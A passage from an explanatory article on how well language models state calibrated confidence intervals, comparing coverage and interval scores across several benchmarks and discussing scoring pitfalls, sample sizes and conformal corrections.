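| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1%, 8.62 | not available | 65.0%, 8.29 |

At low effort, GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.5 had practically the same score, although their coverage differed by 12 percentage points. Opus 4.5 must have made up for its extra misses with narrower intervals or closer misses. More effort clearly helped Opus 4.5, but the changes for GPT-5.1 were small enough to be due to chance.

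Models also did better when the prompt named the coverage level. When the prompt asked for an interval without specifying 90%, GPT-5.4's coverage fell from 75.3% to 68.2% and its score worsened from 7.32 to 11.44. Opus 4.6's results changed by similar amounts. A test that leaves the level out therefore partly measures whether the model guesses the intended level.

Coverage was lower for larger quantities. Most models' intervals contained more than 80% of answers between 1 and 10 but less than 65% of answers above 100,000, and several models' intervals contained less than half of the answers above 100,000. The log interval score was best for answers between 1 and 10 and between 100 and 1,000. It was worse for fractions and much worse for the largest quantities, where Gemini 3 Pro scored 23.7. Logarithms remove the effect of units from the score, so the models must have made larger relative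 errors on these questions. One possible cause is that they confused thousands with millions.

### Other tests and newer models

*FinBench*, the benchmark for financial forecasts, requires 80% intervals for a share's return over part of a trading day. Its published results come from a trial run of 33 forecasts for three technology shares on one day in January 2025. For the morning forecasts, *FinBench* reports coverage between 81% and 83% for six models, each with three forecasts. But coverage over three forecasts can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so these figures must measure something else. The trial shows that the scoring code runs, but not how well the models are calibrated.

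Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, found much worse coverage than Qin and Andriushchenko did. They asked 11 models for 95% intervals for 400 population statistics, such as the share of Germans who are extremely conscientious, and coverage ranged from 9% to 44%. Part of the gap may come from the wording, because a model asked for a "95% confidence interval" for a survey percentage may give an interval that reflects only the survey's sampling error and not the model's own uncertainty. More reasoning effort widened the intervals but did not consistently improve coverage, so the gain Opus 4.5 made on news questions may not carry over to other tasks.

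Hobor and colleagues used a version of conformal prediction that scales its correction to the width of the model's stated interval. It divides the error on each calibration question by the width of the interval stated for that question, then finds the required quantile of these ratios. Each corrected interval extends that many original widths on either side of the model's best estimate. The multiplier was typically between 2 and 5, so the corrected intervals were typically 4 to 10 times as wide as the originals. This version suits questions on very different scales and preserves the model's distinctions between easy and hard questions.

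In *Predictive Credit*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek V4 to forecast how planned changes to machine-learning experiments would affect their results. They graded its 80% intervals with the interval score at α = 0.2. On 144 experiments with public datasets, the intervals contained the actual result 46% to 54% of the time, depending on what information the model received.

Among experiments whose result changed by at least 0.01, coverage was only 24% to 31%. This figure is hard to interpret because the group is selected for surprising outcomes, which even a perfect forecaster's intervals miss more often. If outcomes follow a standard normal distribution, an honest 90% interval contains only 25% of the outcomes more than 1.5 from zero. Qin and Andriushchenko's grouping by the size of the answer has the same problem, but probably to a much smaller degree, because most of the difference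 between an answer of 5 and one of 500,000 is clear from the question.

Not every test finds overconfidence. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave six models the published plans of economic studies and asked them to forecast the results. The main sample had 1,459 questions from 36 papers first released in 2026. Vivalt tested each model only on papers released after its knowledge cutoff, so the newest models were tested on fewer papers. GPT-5.1's 80% intervals contained the result 65.3% of the time, significantly less than 80%. Coverage for the other five models, which included Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, ranged from 74.7% to 82.9%, and none differed significantly from 80%. Wider intervals also tended to go with larger errors, so the widths partly reflected how hard each result was to predict.

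These results do not show that newer models have solved the problem. Opus 4.6 was among the five well-calibrated models in Vivalt's test, but its 90% intervals covered only 73.6% of outcomes in Qin and Andriushchenko's test. The task and the prompt must matter too. Vivalt supplied detailed study plans and told the models to allow for sampling error as well as uncertainty about the effect. The evidence is also weaker than the number of questions suggests, because results within a paper are related, and GPT-6 Astra's figures are based on 21 papers.

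In another recent test, *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to forecast quantities in FreeCiv, a strategy game played here between computer-controlled civilisations. The models read a report on the first 60 turns of a game and gave quantiles for later turns. Their central 90% intervals should have contained about 90% of outcomes, but contained between 22% and 77%. Lee and colleagues used the lowest reasoning setting where they could choose one, so the models might have done better with more reasoning.

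| Test | Quantity | Stated level | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein and colleagues | Powers of ten | 99% | about 65% on average |
| Qin and Andriushchenko | Quantities in the news | 90% | about 62% to 79% |
| Hobor and colleagues | Population statistics | 95% | 9% to 44% |
| Ning and colleagues | Machine-learning experiments | 80% | 46% to 54% |
| Lee and colleagues | A strategy game | 90% | 22% to 77% |
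| Vivalt | Results of economic studies | 80% | 65% to 83% |

### Comparing scores across levels

An evaluator can't compare interval scores at different confidence levels directly, because the best possible score depends on the level. For a standard normal belief, the honest interval has an expected score of (4/α) × φ(z), where z is the upper endpoint and φ is the density. This is 3.51 at 80%, 4.13 at 90%, 4.68 at 95% and 5.78 at 99%, so the same perfect forecaster seems to get worse as the requested confidence rises.

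The level also affects how heavily the score penalizes miscalibration. In FermiEval, the conformal correction improved scores by 59% at the 99% level and by only 25% at the 90% level. The models gave similar intervals at both levels, but the penalty for each unit of miss was ten times as large at 99%, so the larger improvement doesn't mean that their beliefs were worse at that level.

This matters for one of Qin and Andriushchenko's findings. They asked GPT-5.1, Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro for 80%, 90% and 95% intervals. For GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.5, the log interval score improved at higher levels, even though coverage fell further short of the target. Qin and Andriushchenko don't state outright whether α changed with the level in this comparison. The table shows how fixing α or changing it with the level would affect the score of a model whose intervals widen too little as the level rises, if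 outcomes are standard normal. The coverage figures are invented but follow the pattern they describe.

| Requested level | Interval | Coverage | Score with matching α | Score with α = 0.1 throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | ±1.00 | 68% | 3.67 | 5.33 |
| 90% | ±1.15 | 75% | 4.78 | 4.78 |
| 95% | ±1.28 | 80% | 6.35 | 4.46 |

With a matching α, the score gets steadily worse. With α fixed at 0.1, it improves, as in the published result. Qin and Andriushchenko also explain the improvement only by saying that wider intervals reduced the penalties by more than they added in width, and don't mention a change in the penalty per unit. They therefore probably used α = 0.1 for all three levels, though this is an inference. If so, the finding means that these models' "95%" intervals work better as 90% intervals than their "90%" intervals do, not that the models are better at stating 95% intervals.

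Rescaling doesn't make scores comparable across levels either. Multiplying by α/2, as the weighted interval score does, turns the perfect forecaster's scores into 0.35, 0.21 and 0.12 at 80%, 90% and 95%, so the forecaster now seems to improve as the level rises. Comparing each model with a simple reference forecast at the same level is safer.

### How a few misses decide the average

At high confidence levels, a few far misses can determine a model's average score. In FermiEval, a miss by ten powers of ten at the 99% level adds a penalty of 2,000 points, which raises the average over 500 questions by 4. After correction, the best and worst models at that level differed by 16, so four such misses could account for the whole gap. At the 95% level, Grok beat GPT-4o-mini by 0.11 after correction, while making a single miss larger by one power of ten adds 0.08 to a model's average.

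Logarithms reduce this problem but don't remove it. In Qin and Andriushchenko's test, missing by a factor of 1,000 adds a penalty of 20 × 6.9 = 138, which raises the average over 1,000 questions by 0.14. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 differed by 0.32, so two or three answers in the wrong unit could have produced the difference.

The table shows how many independent questions an evaluator needs for the standard error of the average score to be 5% of that average, assuming outcomes are standard normal.

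| Level | Honest interval | Interval of ±1 at every level |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 230 | 370 |
| 90% | 280 | 690 |
| 95% | 370 | 1,050 |
| 99% | 880 | 1,580 |

Testing overconfident forecasters takes larger samples because more of their score comes from misses. Real language models probably require even more questions, since their errors have heavier tails than a normal distribution. Conformal corrections also depend on a few large errors. With 500 calibration questions and a 99% target, the fifth-largest error sets the adjustment for every interval, so a few wrong reference answers could make all the corrected intervals too wide.

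Related questions reduce the effective sample size further. In Ning and colleagues' experiments with public datasets, one dataset supplied 6 of the 144 experiments but 37% of the total point-forecast error, so they resampled whole datasets to estimate uncertainty. When they gave the model an AI-written explanation of why a change should work, its average interval score worsened by 0.026, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.015 to 0.082. Comparing models on the same questions also helps reduce uncertainty, because a question that every model forecasts badly then affects the difference between their average scores less than it affects each average.

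*Evolving with Open Worlds* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) limits the influence of extreme scores in another way. It compares 23 forecasting systems by the weighted interval score within each question, counts each system's wins, and never averages raw scores across questions with different units. It also reports a relative version of the score, on which 22 systems lie between 0.74 and 1.11 and the other has 4.15, most likely because of a few extreme misses. Counting wins stops such misses from dominating, but it creates the incentives of a contest, where a slightly narrower interval wins most of the time. This makes win counts a poor reward for training, though they are a reasonable way to describe finished forecasts.

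### Separating knowledge from calibration

Different faults can produce the same interval score. Suppose three forecasters state 90% intervals and get the same score. The first is calibrated but poorly informed, so outcomes vary around its forecasts with a standard deviation of 1.29. The other two are better informed and could achieve a standard deviation of 1, but one states intervals that are too narrow and the other puts its intervals 0.74 too low.

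| Forecaster | Width | Miss penalty | Score | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly informed but calibrated | 4.25 | 1.08 | 5.33 | 90% |
| Intervals too narrow | 2.00 | 3.33 | 5.33 | 68% |
| Intervals too low | 3.29 | 2.04 | 5.33 | 81% |

Splitting the score into width and miss penalty, as *Retrieval-Corrected Conformal Prediction for Time Series* (2026) does for statistical forecasting models, shows that these forecasters differ. Coverage also helps, but neither measure is enough to find the cause, because coverage can be low when intervals are too narrow or when they are in the wrong place.

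Ning and colleagues' results show why the split is useful. In 120 simulated experiments, the AI-written explanations doubled the average width of DeepSeek V4's 80% intervals for changes in accuracy, from 4.6 to 9.4 percentage points. Coverage rose only from 59% to 61%, and the average score worsened from 19.3 to 23.1. Subtracting the width leaves a miss penalty of 14.7 without the explanations and 13.8 with them. The explanations added 4.7 points of width but reduced the penalty by only 0.9 points, so most of the extra width must have been added where it did little to reduce the penalty. Someone who saw only the widths might have concluded that the explanations had made the model suitably cautious.

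An evaluator can detect intervals in the wrong place by counting misses above and below separately. Lee and colleagues ran a similar check on the 75% quantile, which outcomes should exceed 25% of the time. For forecasts 150 turns ahead, outcomes exceeded the models' 75% quantiles 56% of the time on average. The models had underestimated how strongly the civilisations would grow. Widening the intervals equally on both sides would have raised coverage without correcting that mistake.

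Lee and colleagues also measured the excess score directly. They replayed each game 1,000 times from the same point to get a close estimate of the true distribution of outcomes. They used a score close to the CRPS, calculated from the pinball losses at the stated quantiles. The best model's excess was 0.40, compared with 0.07 for a simple rule that added the average change in other games to the current value. The rule used data on how other games developed, which the models did not have, so much of the models' excess probably reflects missing knowledge of the game.

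Real events happen only once, so evaluators of ordinary forecasts need other reference points. *OpenEstimate* (2025) compares models' beliefs about 178 real-world statistics with estimates from a handful of samples from the same population, and finds that the models often do no better. For intervals, an evaluator can report the score before and after a conformal correction fitted on separate questions, and the score of a simple reference forecast at the same level. The improvement from the correction shows roughly how much miscalibration worsens the model's score, and comparing the corrected score with the reference score shows whether the model's intervals contain any useful information about the questions.
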